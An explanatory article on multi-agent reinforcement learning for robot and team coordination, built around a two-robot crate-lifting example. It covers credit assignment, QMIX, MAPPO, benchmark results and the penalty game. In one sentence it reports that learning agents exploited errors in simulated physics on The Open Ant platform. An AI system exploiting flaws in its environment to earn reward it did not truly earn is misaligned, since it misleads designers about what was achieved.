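# Multi-agent reinforcement learning for coordination: sample efficiency, reward maximisation and calibrated uncertainty

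## Teams, shared rewards and expensive trials

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in the same environment. An agent is anything that observes and acts, such as a robot, a character in a video game or a controller for one section of a wing. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, and it learns to behave in ways that earn more reward over time. Each agent's results also depend on what the others do. Agents that all receive the same reward form a team and must learn to coordinate.

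Many of the best-known successes of multi-agent reinforcement learning come from games and simulators, where a failed attempt has almost no consequences. In engineering, each trial can require a physical experiment or a long simulation, or risk damage. Does learning to cooperate by trial and error still make sense under those conditions?

Physical trials can damage the objects a robot handles. Voigt and Haddadin (2026), in *Models Matter*, had single robot arms learn 22 tasks that involved pushing plugs, keys and sockets into tight-fitting counterparts, with 500 physical trials per run. In the most destructive setting that they ran in full, where the learning algorithm commanded forces directly, the arms damaged or destroyed 26 objects under one standard algorithm and 31 under another. They did not run one further setting on all the tasks because its breakage exceeded their safety limit.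 A method whose controller limits contact forces by construction learned the same tasks with no damage beyond normal wear, so the breakage was not due to trial and error alone.

Simulated trials can also take a lot of computation. Montalà, Font and colleagues (2026), in *High-lift Wing Separation Control via Bayesian Optimization and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to control air jets on an aircraft wing. Each episode (one complete run) took about 800 minutes to simulate, and training used about 48,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor working for an hour).

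When roboticists have a fast simulator, they avoid most of the expense of physical trials by training in simulation and then copying the learned behaviour onto hardware. According to *Multi-Robot Collaboration through Reinforcement Learning and Abstract Simulation* (2025), learning to play the video game Dota 2 took ten months on thousands of processors, and training on that scale would be too expensive and slow with physical robots. In *Learning Multi-Humanoid Pickup and Transport via Decentralized Object-Centric Control*, Pandit, Gadde and colleagues (2026) spent about 200 GPU-hours teaching simulated humanoid robots to pick up and carry objects in teams, then ran the learned behaviour on two real humanoids with no further training.

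This only works if the simulator is accurate as well as fast. Learning agents can exploit errors in the simulated physics, as they did in early experiments with *The Open Ant* (2026), a robot platform for reinforcement learning research. Transfer to real robots may also be limited to easier cases. In *Multi-Quadruped Cooperative Object Transport* (2025), teams of two to four quadruped robots lifted real boxes together, but the boxes weighed only 1–2 kg for safety.

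### The criticism

In *ARCO-BO*, a paper on engineering design, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) work on Bayesian optimisation, which uses a statistical model to choose each costly evaluation. In their introduction, they say MARL learns coordination directly from interaction and suits changing or partly hidden environments where nobody can sensibly write the rules by hand. But they object that many MARL methods concentrate on maximising reward and "fall short in sample efficiency and calibrated uncertainty", which limits their use in expensive design tasks.

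Wang and colleagues make three claims in that sentence. The first is that MARL methods prioritise a high total reward over whatever else a designer may need. The second is that their sample efficiency is low, meaning they need too many trials to reach a given performance. The third is that MARL agents mostly lack calibrated estimates of their uncertainty. An agent's uncertainty is calibrated if its stated confidence matches what happens, so that events it gives an 80% chance occur about 80% of the time.

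Each claim can be true without the others. A large number of trials matters much less when the simulator is cheap, but the trained team may still be unable to recognise a load heavier than any it has practised on. A team could also learn from very few trials and still give no usable estimate of its own confidence.

Wang and colleagues offer this as motivation and do not test it. They cite no source for the sentence (the nearest citations are to three general surveys of MARL), and their experiments compare ARCO-BO only with other forms of Bayesian optimisation. The word "many" also allows for exceptions. Still, their setting explains the concern. In their first test problem each agent has 20 evaluations, far too few for a learner that needs hundreds of episodes.

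In the journal version, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also define agents differently from MARL, as sources of design evaluations such as simulators, experiments or manufacturing sites. Each source has its own function to optimise, and the sources cooperate by exchanging hints about where to look next. What one laboratory tries does not change another's result, whereas MARL agents act in the same world at the same time, so one agent's move changes what another's move achieves.

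### Two robots and a crate

Suppose two robots must lift a crate from a table to a set height and keep it level, and the crate is too heavy for either robot alone. *DeReCo* (Shibata, Sota and colleagues, 2026) studies a very similar task, in which two wheeled robots grasp an object from opposite ends and raise it to 0.8 metres. That set-up provides real values for most of the terms that follow.

A **policy** is a rule that gives an action for each situation. Shibata and colleagues use a neural network as the policy. Its 27 inputs include the robot's joint angles, the object's position relative to the gripper and coarse force signals from the fingers. Its six outputs drive the base, the arm and the grip.

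The **joint action** is the combination of all agents' actions at one step. If each of the two robots could only lift, hold or lower, there would be nine joint actions, and the crate would rise level only when both chose to lift. The number of joint actions grows quickly with the number of robots, reaching 243 for five.

The **reward** measures how well the team is doing at each step. Shibata and colleagues add up five terms, which cover bringing the gripper near the grasp point, grasping, both robots grasping at once, closeness to the target position and keeping the object level. Closeness to the target has the largest weight, 20, compared with 7.5 for the joint grasp and 3 or 4 for the others.

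The **return** is the sum of rewards from now on, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_{t+k}$ is the reward $k$ steps ahead, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35, and one twenty steps from now counts for about 0.12, so a quick lift earns a higher return than a slow one. Chance affects every episode (a gripper slips, a sensor misreads), so the agents aim for the highest average return, called the expected return.

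A **Markov game**, or stochastic game, is the general framework for several agents. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, the agents choose a joint action $\mathbf{a}$, and the pair $(s, \mathbf{a})$ determines the probabilities of the next state. Each agent $i$ then receives its own reward $R_i(s, \mathbf{a})$, and these rewards may conflict. If two firms owned the two robots and each paid for its own robot's battery, each would prefer the other's robot to bear the weight. *A Survey of Multi Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Cheruiyot, Kiprotich and colleagues, 2025) classes such problems as noncooperative MARL, where researchers look for equilibria.

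An **equilibrium** is a combination of strategies from which no agent gains by changing only its own. Suppose each robot can rise quickly or slowly. The team earns 10 if both rise quickly, 6 if both rise slowly, and 0 if they differ, because the crate tips. Both quick is an equilibrium, since a robot that slows down on its own takes the team from 10 to 0. Both slow is also an equilibrium, since a robot that speeds up on its own takes the team from 6 to 0. With a shared reward, the best joint policy is always an equilibrium, but an equilibrium is not always the best joint policy. A team that has settled on slow cannot improve if only one robot tries a different speed.

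The standard model of a cooperative team is the **Dec-POMDP** (decentralised partially observable Markov decision process). Unlike in a plain Markov game, the whole team shares one reward and each agent sees only part of the state. The components below follow the definition in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024).

| Component | Meaning | Two robots and a crate |
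|---|---|---|
| Agents | A finite set of decision-makers | The two robots |
| States | The true condition of the world, with probabilities for where it starts | Positions of robots and crate; the crate's mass and friction |
| Actions | What each agent can do; one action from each makes a joint action | Move the base or arm, tighten the grip |
| Transition function | Probability of each next state, given the state and joint action | Whether the crate rises, tilts or slips |
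| Reward function | One number for the whole team, given the state and joint action | High when the crate is level and near its target |
| Observations | What each agent can perceive | Its own joint angles, the crate's position, forces at its fingers |
| Observation function | Probability of what the agents perceive, given the joint action and new state | How reliably the sensors register a slip |
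| Horizon | Number of steps until the end | The time limit for a lift |
| Discount factor | Weight on later rewards | Preference for an early lift |

Shibata and colleagues give each robot its own reward, but they train the robots to maximise the sum of the two returns, so the team still has a single goal.

Partial observation makes memory useful. Neither robot knows the crate's mass or receives the other's sensor readings. If a robot sensed the crate slip a moment ago, its current reading may no longer show this. Amato therefore defines an agent's local policy as a rule for choosing its next action based on its whole history of actions and observations. A solution to the Dec-POMDP is a joint policy, which consists of one local policy for each agent.

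In **centralised training with decentralised execution**, the learning algorithm may use all information about every agent, but each finished policy uses only what its own agent can observe. The usual method trains a policy for each agent alongside a critic that estimates returns. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the policy as $\pi_i(a_i \mid o_i)$, which depends on agent $i$'s own observation $o_i$, and the critic as $V(s)$ or $Q_i(s, a_1, \dots, a_N)$, which uses the full state and possibly everyone's actions. In Shibata and colleagues' work, the critic receives both robots' observations and the object's mass, friction and shape. The real robots run without the critic, and each robot's policy uses only its own 27-number observation.

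Amato describes centralised training for decentralised execution as the most common approach. It requires a separate training phase with access to privileged information, and a simulator is the natural place for that. Shibata and colleagues ran 512 simulations in parallel, then gave the finished policies five real attempts on each of two unfamiliar objects. The robots succeeded in nine of the ten attempts. Without such a phase, Amato notes, agents have to learn during live interaction, with no prior coordination.

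The last distinction concerns what the agents learn. **Model-free** methods learn values or policies directly from trials. **Model-based** methods first learn to predict the environment, such as how the crate moves when one arm rises faster than the other, and then plan or train using those predictions. Trials inside the learned model use up no real crates. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2022) took this approach in *Centralized Model and Exploration Policy for Multi-Agent RL* because existing team methods need too many trials to be practical where interaction is costly. But an inaccurate model can lead to poor behaviour, as Cheruiyot and colleagues point out. According to Amato, the vast majority of cooperative methods are still model-free.

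### A policy is not a design

Before a lift, an engineer chooses how far apart the robots grip the crate, how stiff their wrists are and how fast they rise. These settings form a short list of numbers, $x$, called a design. One lift with them gives one score, $y = f(x) + \text{noise}$, and counts as a single evaluation, however long it takes.

A policy is a function that specifies how to act in each situation, such as when the crate tilts left, when it tilts right or when a partner starts late. An episode yields a reward at every step, so "one trial" may mean a step or an episode, and neither is the same unit as one evaluation of a design.

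The wing study searched for both fixed jet settings and a control policy. Montalà and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, with 19 simulations, to choose steady velocities for the air jets on two parts of the wing, which together determined the velocity of the third jet. Their reinforcement learning agents instead learned a policy that reads 234 pressure values and resets the jets 120 times in each episode. The reported layer sizes imply a network of roughly 380,000 adjustable weights. Training took 990 episodes, counting a separate episode for each of three slices of the wing. That corresponds to 330 flow simulations, each over a stretch of wing three times as wide. Comparing 19 with 990 therefore mixes different units, and it also compares a search for two fixed numbers with a search for a rule that responds to the flow.

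The border between the two is not sharp, because a policy with only a few adjustable numbers can itself serve as a design. The method that caused no unusual damage in the study by Voigt and Haddadin works much like this. It fixes the phases of an insertion and the form of the force control in advance, which leaves 33 parameters to learn, and it learned each task on real hardware in under an hour. Methods that search over designs work best with few variables, so this approach does not suit a network with hundreds of thousands of weights.

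Wang and colleagues aim their criticism at design tasks, which need only a good set of fixed settings. A team that learns a full policy for such a task solves a harder problem than necessary and uses more trials to do it. If the crate may shift during the lift, though, the best fixed settings may not be good enough, and a low trial count is then a poor reason to prefer them. Any comparison between MARL and Bayesian optimisation therefore depends largely on whether the task requires a policy or fixed settings.

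## How agents learn to coordinate from a shared reward

In the earlier crate example, the two robots earn 10 if both rise quickly, 6 if both rise slowly and 0 if they differ. Neither robot knows these numbers at the start, so they have to learn to pick the same speed, preferably the fast one.

Many methods start from **Q-learning**. The learner keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of the reward that each action $a$ brings. After every trial it moves the estimate for the action it took towards the reward $r$ it received:

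$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(a)\,]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1; at 0.5, the estimate moves halfway to the reward $r$. In a task with many steps, the estimates also depend on the situation, and the learner replaces $r$ with $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$, the current reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but occasionally explores by trying another at random.

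### Independent learners

In **independent Q-learning**, each robot applies this rule to its own actions and treats the other robot as part of the environment. Here is one possible run of five trials, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and every estimate starting at 0.

| Trial | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Team reward | Robot 1's estimates (quick, slow) | Robot 2's estimates (quick, slow) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slow | slow | 6 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
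| 2 | quick | slow | 0 | 0, 3 | 0, 1.5 |
| 3 | slow | slow | 6 | 0, 4.5 | 0, 3.75 |
| 4 | slow | quick | 0 | 0, 2.25 | 0, 3.75 |
| 5 | slow | slow | 6 | 0, 4.125 | 0, 4.875 |

In trial 2, robot 2 repeated its action from trial 1, but its estimate for "slow" fell by half because robot 1 had tried something else. Robot 2 has no record of what robot 1 did, only the team's reward, so it cannot tell how much of that reward was due to its own action. This is the **credit assignment** problem of working out what each member should learn from a single team reward.

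The values the robots are estimating also change as they learn. If robot 2 picks its speed at random, "quick" earns robot 1 an average of 5 and "slow" earns 3. Once robot 2 picks quick only 5% of the time, quick earns robot 1 an average of 0.5 and slow earns 5.7. The crate is the same, but robot 2's behaviour has changed. This is called **non-stationarity**, where each agent's environment shifts because the others are learning too. Quick is the better choice for robot 1 only while robot 2 picks quick more than 37.5% of the time. If both robots favour slow and each picks quick 5% of the time, they try quick together about once in 400 lifts.

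For a single agent in a fixed environment, Q-learning reaches the correct values if the agent tries every action in every state often enough and gradually lowers its learning rate. That guarantee does not carry over to teams. Claus and Boutilier proved a weaker result in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (1998). In a repeated one-step game with a shared reward, independent learners almost surely settle on an equilibrium if they gradually explore less, but it may not be the best one. The robots above are heading for the slow equilibrium.

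One remedy is to make the learners optimistic. If a robot never lowers an estimate, two lifts in which both robots rise quickly put "quick" ahead (at 7.5, while "slow" can never pass 6), and later failures do not lower it. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe several versions of this idea. Ignoring every decrease provably leads to the best joint policy if outcomes involve no chance and there is only one best joint action. If outcomes do involve chance, an action that got lucky once would permanently keep its high value. Other versions therefore lower estimates more slowly than they raise them, or ignore decreases often at first and less often as training goes on.

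Modern independent learners replace the table with a neural network that reads the agent's history of observations. Schäfer, Slumbers and colleagues (2023), in *Ensemble Value Functions for Efficient Exploration in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, write the error that agent $i$ tries to reduce as

$$\big[\,Q_i(h_i, a_i) - r - \gamma \max_{a'} \bar{Q}_i(h'_i, a')\,\big]^2$$

where $h_i$ is the agent's history, $h'_i$ its history one step later, and $\bar{Q}_i$ a slightly older copy of the network that keeps the target steady between updates. The network trains on a stored memory of past trials. With several learners, this memory creates a further problem, since an old trial shows how the partner used to behave.

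### Values for joint actions

Claus and Boutilier compared independent learners with **joint-action learners**, which can see what their partners do. A joint-action learner keeps a value for every combination of actions and counts how often its partner has chosen each one. It then values its own action by averaging over what the partner is likely to do:

$$\text{EV}(a_1) = \sum_{a_2} Q(a_1, a_2)\,\Pr(a_2)$$

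After the five trials above, such a learner in robot 1's place would value "both slow" at 5.25 and expect robot 2 to be slow 80% of the time. It would therefore value "slow" at 4.2 (0.8 × 5.25), almost the same as the independent learner's 4.125. Even if it later learned that "both quick" pays 10, it would value "quick" at only 2 (0.2 × 10) as long as that expectation held, so it would still make the inferior choice, "slow".

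In Claus and Boutilier's experiments on a game with two equally good ways to coordinate, joint-action learners did only slightly better than independent learners over 100 runs. They explain that a joint-action learner averages its values for each combination of actions over its partner's habits, which gives roughly the values an independent learner already has. In games that penalise failed coordination, learners are even more likely to settle on an inferior outcome.

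A more drastic option is a single learner that chooses everyone's actions at once. It has to choose among a very large number of joint actions, and it can produce what Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, call a lazy agent. Once one robot has learned something useful, the other's exploration mostly reduces the team's reward, so the learner keeps the second robot out of the way. In their two-player maze tasks, the fully central learner consistently failed.

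### Dividing the team's value

**Value decomposition** takes a middle course. Training uses one value for the whole team, $Q_{tot}$, but builds it from individual values, and each agent needs only its own to act. In value-decomposition networks (VDN), Sunehag and colleagues simply add them up:

$$Q_{tot} = Q_1(h_1, a_1) + Q_2(h_2, a_2) + \dots + Q_n(h_n, a_n)$$

After each trial, the algorithm compares $Q_{tot}$ with the team's reward plus the discounted value of the next step, then adjusts all the individual values to shrink the difference.

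Suppose two robots carry separate boxes and the team earns 1 for each robot that works. Robot 1 works, robot 2 idles and the team earns 1. If robot 2 learned independently, it would raise its value for idling, although idling contributed nothing. Sunehag and colleagues call this a spurious reward. Value decomposition networks (VDN) instead train the sum of the robots' values to match the team reward. If robot 1's value for working is 0.8 and robot 2's value for idling is 0.2, the sum is correct and neither value changes. Once the robots have tried all the combinations, the sums can match the rewards only if each robot values working exactly 1 more than idling, whatever its partner does. The robots learn this without separately designed rewards. In the maze tasks, VDN did much better than either independent or fully central learning.

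Addition works when the agents' contributions are separate, but often they aren't. In the first game below, taken from Rashid and colleagues, each agent chooses A or B.

| Joint action | Game 1: reward | Game 1: closest VDN values | Game 2: reward | Game 2: closest QMIX values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| B, B | 8 | 6.5 | 8 | 8 |

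If the joint values were sums of the agents' individual values, the rewards for (A, A) and (B, B) would have the same total as those for (A, B) and (B, A). In game 1 the totals are 8 and 2. VDN's best fit by squared error undervalues the best joint action by 1.5.

This can lead to a wrong decision earlier in a task. Rashid and colleagues let one agent first choose between game 1 and a game that always gives a reward of 7. The best outcome of game 1 gives 8, but VDN learned a value of about 6.5 for it, so the agent chose the other game.

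Their own method, **QMIX**, replaces the sum with a small neural network that mixes the individual values into $Q_{tot}$. The mixing may be as complicated as necessary, and may depend on the full state of the environment, under one condition:

$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

QMIX allows only non-negative weights in its mixing network, so raising any agent's own value can never lower the team's. If every agent picks the action with its own highest value, the team therefore gets its highest joint value. For five robots with three actions each, this means comparing 15 values rather than 243. The mixing network is no longer needed after training. QMIX represents game 1 exactly and collected the reward of 8 in the two-stage task.

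QMIX cannot represent game 2 because it needs a single ranking of each agent's own actions that holds whatever the partner does. In game 2, A is better if the partner picks A (2 against 1), and B is better if the partner picks B (8 against 1). The closest fit still ranks the best joint action highest, so the error does no harm in this game.

The crate game has the same structure as game 2, and its outcome depends on which actions the robots have been trying. If they try all four joint actions equally often, the closest QMIX fit gives 10 to "both quick" and 2 to everything else, so the robots choose quick. If each robot already picks slow 80% of the time, the closest fit gives 6 to "both slow" and about 1.1 to everything else, so the robots stay slow even though their data include some lifts where both were quick and earned a reward of 10.

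Later methods such as QTRAN and QPLEX remove some or all of this restriction, but are harder to train. In Rashid and colleagues' tests, QTRAN barely beat independent Q-learning on fairly easy tasks. Methods in this family also tend to overestimate values, because the highest of many noisy estimates is usually too high. *QSIM* (2026) changes how QMIX computes its targets to reduce this bias, and reports higher win rates with less variation between runs.

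### A critic that sees more than the agents

Another family of methods does not look for the action with the highest value but adjusts each agent's probabilities directly. The most widely used is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, adapted it to teams as **MAPPO** (multi-agent PPO). Training repeats four steps:

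1. The agents act with their current policies and record a batch of trials.
2. A critic network estimates the return to expect from each situation.
3. The algorithm computes an advantage $A_i$ for each action, which measures how much better things went than the critic expected.
4. Each policy makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, in small steps.

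To keep the steps small, the algorithm maximises

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_i \mid o_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_i \mid o_i)}$$

where "clip" holds the ratio $\rho_i$ within the stated limits. If a robot picks quick half the time, quick did better than expected, and $\epsilon = 0.2$, then raising its probability beyond 0.6 earns nothing more in this round. Yu and colleagues found that loose limits often led to worse policies, and so did reusing the same batch too many times. They suspect non-stationarity, since small updates mean that each agent's partners change less between rounds.

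MAPPO's critic receives information about the whole environment. Independent PPO (IPPO) is the same algorithm with a critic that receives only its own agent's observations. Suppose the crate is sometimes heavy, which lowers the expected return from 9 to 4, and the robots cannot detect this. If a lift of the heavy crate returns 5, a critic that receives the mass as input predicts 4, so the lift counts as a success. Without the mass, the critic predicts something in between, say 7, and the robots learn to avoid what was in fact a good lift.

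A shared critic of this kind does not solve credit assignment, because it judges situations and not individual contributions. Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, even class MAPPO as an independent method, on the ground that its critic does not see the agents' joint actions. (An older method, COMA, does use them, to estimate how much each agent's own choice mattered.)

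Corrado and Hanna also show how chance alone can mislead such learners. In their example, two agents each get 12 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they differ, the one that chose A gets 0 and the other gets 6. With random choices, A averages 6 and B averages 4, so both agents should move towards A. But in four plays the agents may happen to differ every time, even if each tries each action exactly twice. A then always gives 0 and B always gives 6, so both agents move towards B, the worse outcome. Corrado and Hanna coordinate the sampling so that the agents try neglected combinations more often. Across a range of games, this raised the probability of reaching the best joint policy by 10–20%.

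### Which method does best

Much of the early evidence comes from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), which Rashid and colleagues introduced. Each agent controls one unit in a battle, sees only its surroundings and fights an army run by the game's built-in rules. In their 2020 results, QMIX had the highest average win rate across 14 scenarios, ahead of VDN, independent Q-learning and COMA. A year later, Yu and colleagues gave each method the same amount of tuning and found that MAPPO and IPPO both did at least as well as QMIX on most of 23 scenarios, and sometimes far better on the hardest ones. In a scenario with six units against eight stronger ones, MAPPO won 88% of games, IPPO 84% and QMIX 9%.

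These rankings are now mainly of historical interest. In 2021, MAPPO won more than 96% of games on 18 of the 23 scenarios, which leaves little room to tell good methods apart. A newer version of the benchmark, SMACv2, randomises unit types and starting positions so that teams cannot rely on one fixed opening.

SMAC may also test the wrong skills. Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, compared eleven algorithms on tasks with no opponent, such as moving shelves in a warehouse or standing on pressure plates to unlock rooms for teammates. Many algorithms that had led on SMAC and a football simulator did worse on these tasks than older standard methods. They suspect that the field has been overfitting to those two benchmarks, where much of the skill lies in beating a scripted opponent.

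More recent comparisons do not rank the methods consistently either. In *SACHI*, Gupta, Hare and colleagues (2026) trained seven common methods for up to two million steps on each of five small tasks, with five runs per method. Higher scores are better, and the scales differ between tasks.

| Method | Reference | Crypto | Speaker–listener | Adversary | Disperse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent Q-learning | −36.1 | 42.4 | −27.7 | 33.5 | −2.36 |
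| VDN | −38.4 | 47.7 | −25.7 | 18.7 | −2.59 |
| QMIX | −28.8 | −14.3 | −18.5 | 10.5 | −2.57 |
| QTRAN | −39.3 | 46.1 | −34.3 | 79.8 | −4.55 |
| QPLEX | −65.7 | 9.0 | −29.5 | 65.7 | −2.99 |
| IPPO | −34.7 | 8.0 | −20.4 | 23.5 | −2.78 |
| MAPPO | −34.6 | 7.3 | −19.4 | 31.8 | −2.54 |

QMIX ranked first of the seven methods on Reference and Speaker–listener, where agents must signal a target to a partner that cannot see it. It ranked last on Crypto and Adversary, which both include an opponent. On Disperse, where each agent must occupy a different zone, plain independent Q-learning was best. Gupta and colleagues ran these baselines to compare them with their own method, so the tuning may not favour the older methods, but that would not explain why the ranking changes so much between tasks. Methods that pass information between the agents' networks scored around −0.4 on Disperse, and all seven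 did badly by comparison. The agents seem to lack information about each other on that task, and dividing credit better does not give them that information.

Centralised training helps on some tasks but not all. The cleanest test is to compare MAPPO with IPPO, which differ only in the critic's input. In Gupta and colleagues' results, MAPPO was clearly ahead on Adversary, slightly ahead on three tasks and level within the error on Crypto. In *TABX* (2026), a fast battle simulator, both did well in most scenarios, but IPPO beat MAPPO in three. *TABX* attributes this to what the agents can see and to the state information available during training. In *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026), whose games mix cooperation with competition, MAPPO earned about twice as much as IPPO in one set of results (62,000 against 31,000), while QMIX and VDN both earned over 100,000.

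A shared critic probably helps most when each agent lacks information that matters. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a perfect score of 25, players see everyone's cards except their own. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, IPPO and MAPPO scored about the same with two players (24.0 and 23.9), but with five players IPPO scored 20.8 and MAPPO scored 23.0. More information does not always help, though. The critic did poorly when Yu and colleagues simply concatenated all the agents' observations as its input, especially with many agents.

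According to the 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, independent methods are surprisingly strong baselines when agents have similar roles and can share one network, but teams will probably need more central structure when their members differ in their observations, actions or constraints.

Central learning may also help only if the team has tried the joint actions it needs to learn about. In *Does Centralized Learning Help Embodied Agents Coordinate* (Atif, Atif and colleagues, 2026), two predators chased two prey on a small grid and a larger one, using tables instead of neural networks. One central table of the team's 25 joint actions did significantly worse than independent learning in 46 of 48 comparisons. Part of the gap came from credit assignment. When independent learners received the team's summed reward instead of their own, equal-speed chases on the small grid took 3.3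 steps longer, and using the joint table added another 4.3.

Central learning clearly helped in one case, the small grid with prey faster than the predators, where choosing the best joint action directly cut the average time to a full catch from 40.8 steps to 23.7. The same approach did not help in any setting on the larger grid. The paper suggests, without testing it directly, that the team had too little experience there, since in at least 80% of cases it had never tried the joint action that its table rated best. The ranking of methods on the larger grid was also fragile, as changing how the independent learners broke ties between equally rated actions changed the winner in four of six settings. One predator can catch prey alone in this task, so the results may understate the benefit of central learning when teamwork is essential.

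Most of these rankings are based on return or win rate, but two teams with the same score may work together quite differently. *Coordination Matters* (Cardei, Landers and Doryab, 2026) tests how agents divide up jobs spread over a map, and counts how often several agents choose the same job. Methods with nearly identical returns differed substantially on this and similar measures. Adding an explicit penalty for such clashes changed the agents' behaviour but had little effect on their return on the task.

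## What maximising expected reward leaves out

The ARCO-BO paper first criticises MARL methods for concentrating on maximising reward. This could be a problem in two ways. The agents may miss the highest reward, because each judges its actions by what its partners happen to be doing at the time. Or they may reach it, but the reward may leave out something the designer needs, such as avoiding failures during training.

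### The penalty game

Claus and Boutilier used a small game to show how agents that pursue reward can miss the best outcome. The game's actions are abstract, but we can illustrate them with the two robots carrying the crate. Suppose the robots reach a pillar, and each can go left, wait or go right. If they go opposite ways, they drop the crate and the team receives a penalty $k < 0$.

| | Robot 2 goes left | Robot 2 waits | Robot 2 goes right |
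|---|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 goes left** | 10 | 0 | $k$ |
| **Robot 1 waits** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Robot 1 goes right** | $k$ | 0 | 10 |

Early in training, robot 2 chooses more or less at random. Robot 1's average rewards are then

$$\text{left (or right)}: \frac{10 + 0 + k}{3}, \qquad \text{wait}: \frac{0 + 2 + 0}{3}$$

Going left earns more on average than waiting only if $k$ is above −8. At $k = -5$ it earns 1.67, against 0.67 for waiting. At $k = -100$ it earns −30, so both robots start to wait. Once both mostly wait, waiting together earns 2 and moving alone earns 0, so neither gains by switching alone. At $k = -100$, going left becomes the better choice only if the partner goes left more than ten times as often as it goes right.

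Claus and Boutilier tested joint-action learners with a penalty $k$ ranging from 0 to −100, averaging over 100 runs. The closer $k$ was to 0, the more likely the learners were to settle on a joint action worth 10. Independent learners followed the same general pattern. A pair of joint-action learners that had settled on waiting kept waiting even though they knew that going left together was worth 10, because each expected the other to wait.

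The threshold of −8 assumes that the partner stays random, but real partners change as they learn. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, ran plain independent Q-learners at $k = -100$ with seven schedules for reducing exploration. The share of runs that ended at a best joint action ranged from 0% under the fastest schedule to 96.6% under the best. Slow schedules may help because they give a small shared preference for one side time to grow before the agents settle on waiting. Good schedules depend on the task, and the researchers found theirs by trial and error.

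This game combines difficulties that researchers have named separately. Matignon and colleagues call an equilibrium **shadowed** by another if some unilateral deviation from the first gives a lower reward than every unilateral deviation from the second. Here, the team gets $k$ if robot 1 goes right while robot 2 goes left, and 0 if robot 1 moves while robot 2 waits. "Both left" is therefore shadowed by "both wait" for any negative $k$.

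**Relative overgeneralisation** is the tendency of learning agents to prefer actions that do fairly well with many partner actions over actions that do very well with only one. In *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013) take the term from earlier work by R. Paul Wiegand. They note that this tendency favours robust solutions over optimal ones, and that robustness may matter more in some problems.

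The robots also have to choose between equally good equilibria, which Matignon and colleagues call the **Pareto-selection** problem. Even if both robots have learned that left and right can each give a reward of 10, one may go left while the other goes right.

### Optimistic, hysteretic and lenient learners

The usual remedies are the optimistic methods from the previous section, which give less weight to low rewards. In a one-step game, a fully **optimistic** learner follows the rule

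$$Q(a) \leftarrow \max\{Q(a),\, r\}$$

In the penalty game, the values of left and right both rise to 10 whatever $k$ is. Distributed Q-learning adds a second rule to stop the robots from then choosing opposite sides. An agent changes its preferred action only when its highest value rises. Because the robots share their reward, they both first receive 10 on the same lift, and each keeps the action it took then.

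Claus and Boutilier's other test, the climbing game, shows how noisy rewards make this rule fail. The reward is 11 if both agents choose A, 7 if both choose B, and −30 if one chooses A and the other B. C is a safe action, with rewards between 0 and 6. In a noisy version, both choosing B gives 14 or 0 with equal probability, so the average is still 7. An optimistic learner records 14 and never lowers it, so it chooses B over the certain 11 from both choosing A.

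**Hysteretic** learners use a smaller learning rate for lowering an estimate ($\beta$) than for raising it ($\alpha$):

$$Q(a) \leftarrow \begin{cases} Q(a) + \alpha\,[r - Q(a)] & \text{if } r \ge Q(a) \\ Q(a) + \beta\,[r - Q(a)] & \text{if } r < Q(a) \end{cases}$$

Against a random partner, an estimate settles where its upward and downward updates balance. In the penalty game, going left therefore has a higher estimate than waiting if $10 + (\beta/\alpha)k > 2$. The rule in effect multiplies the penalty by $\beta/\alpha$, so when $\beta$ is a tenth of $\alpha$, going left keeps the higher estimate until $k$ falls below −80 instead of −8.

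The rule also shrinks updates caused by bad luck. In the noisy climbing game, a pair that always chooses B would value it at about $14/(1 + \beta/\alpha)$, or 12.7 with the same ratio, which is still more than 11. To bring that value below 11, $\beta$ must be more than 27% of $\alpha$, but for A to beat the safe action against a random partner, it must be less than 20%. No fixed ratio meets both conditions, because the learner cannot tell a partner's mistake from an unlucky draw.

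**Lenient** learners start out optimistic and become more realistic with experience. In Panait and colleagues' algorithm each action has a temperature $T$, which starts at 500 and falls by 0.5% each time the agent chooses that action. The agent always learns from a reward at or above its current estimate. It learns from a lower one only with probability

$$0.01 + 2.5^{-2T}$$

With these settings, an agent ignores about 99% of disappointing rewards for roughly the first 1,000 times it chooses an action, and its chance of accepting one reaches 50% only after about 1,400 times. In an example run with noise in every reward, both agents first estimated B's value at 14. They then chose B so often that its temperature dropped, their estimates fell, and they switched to A.

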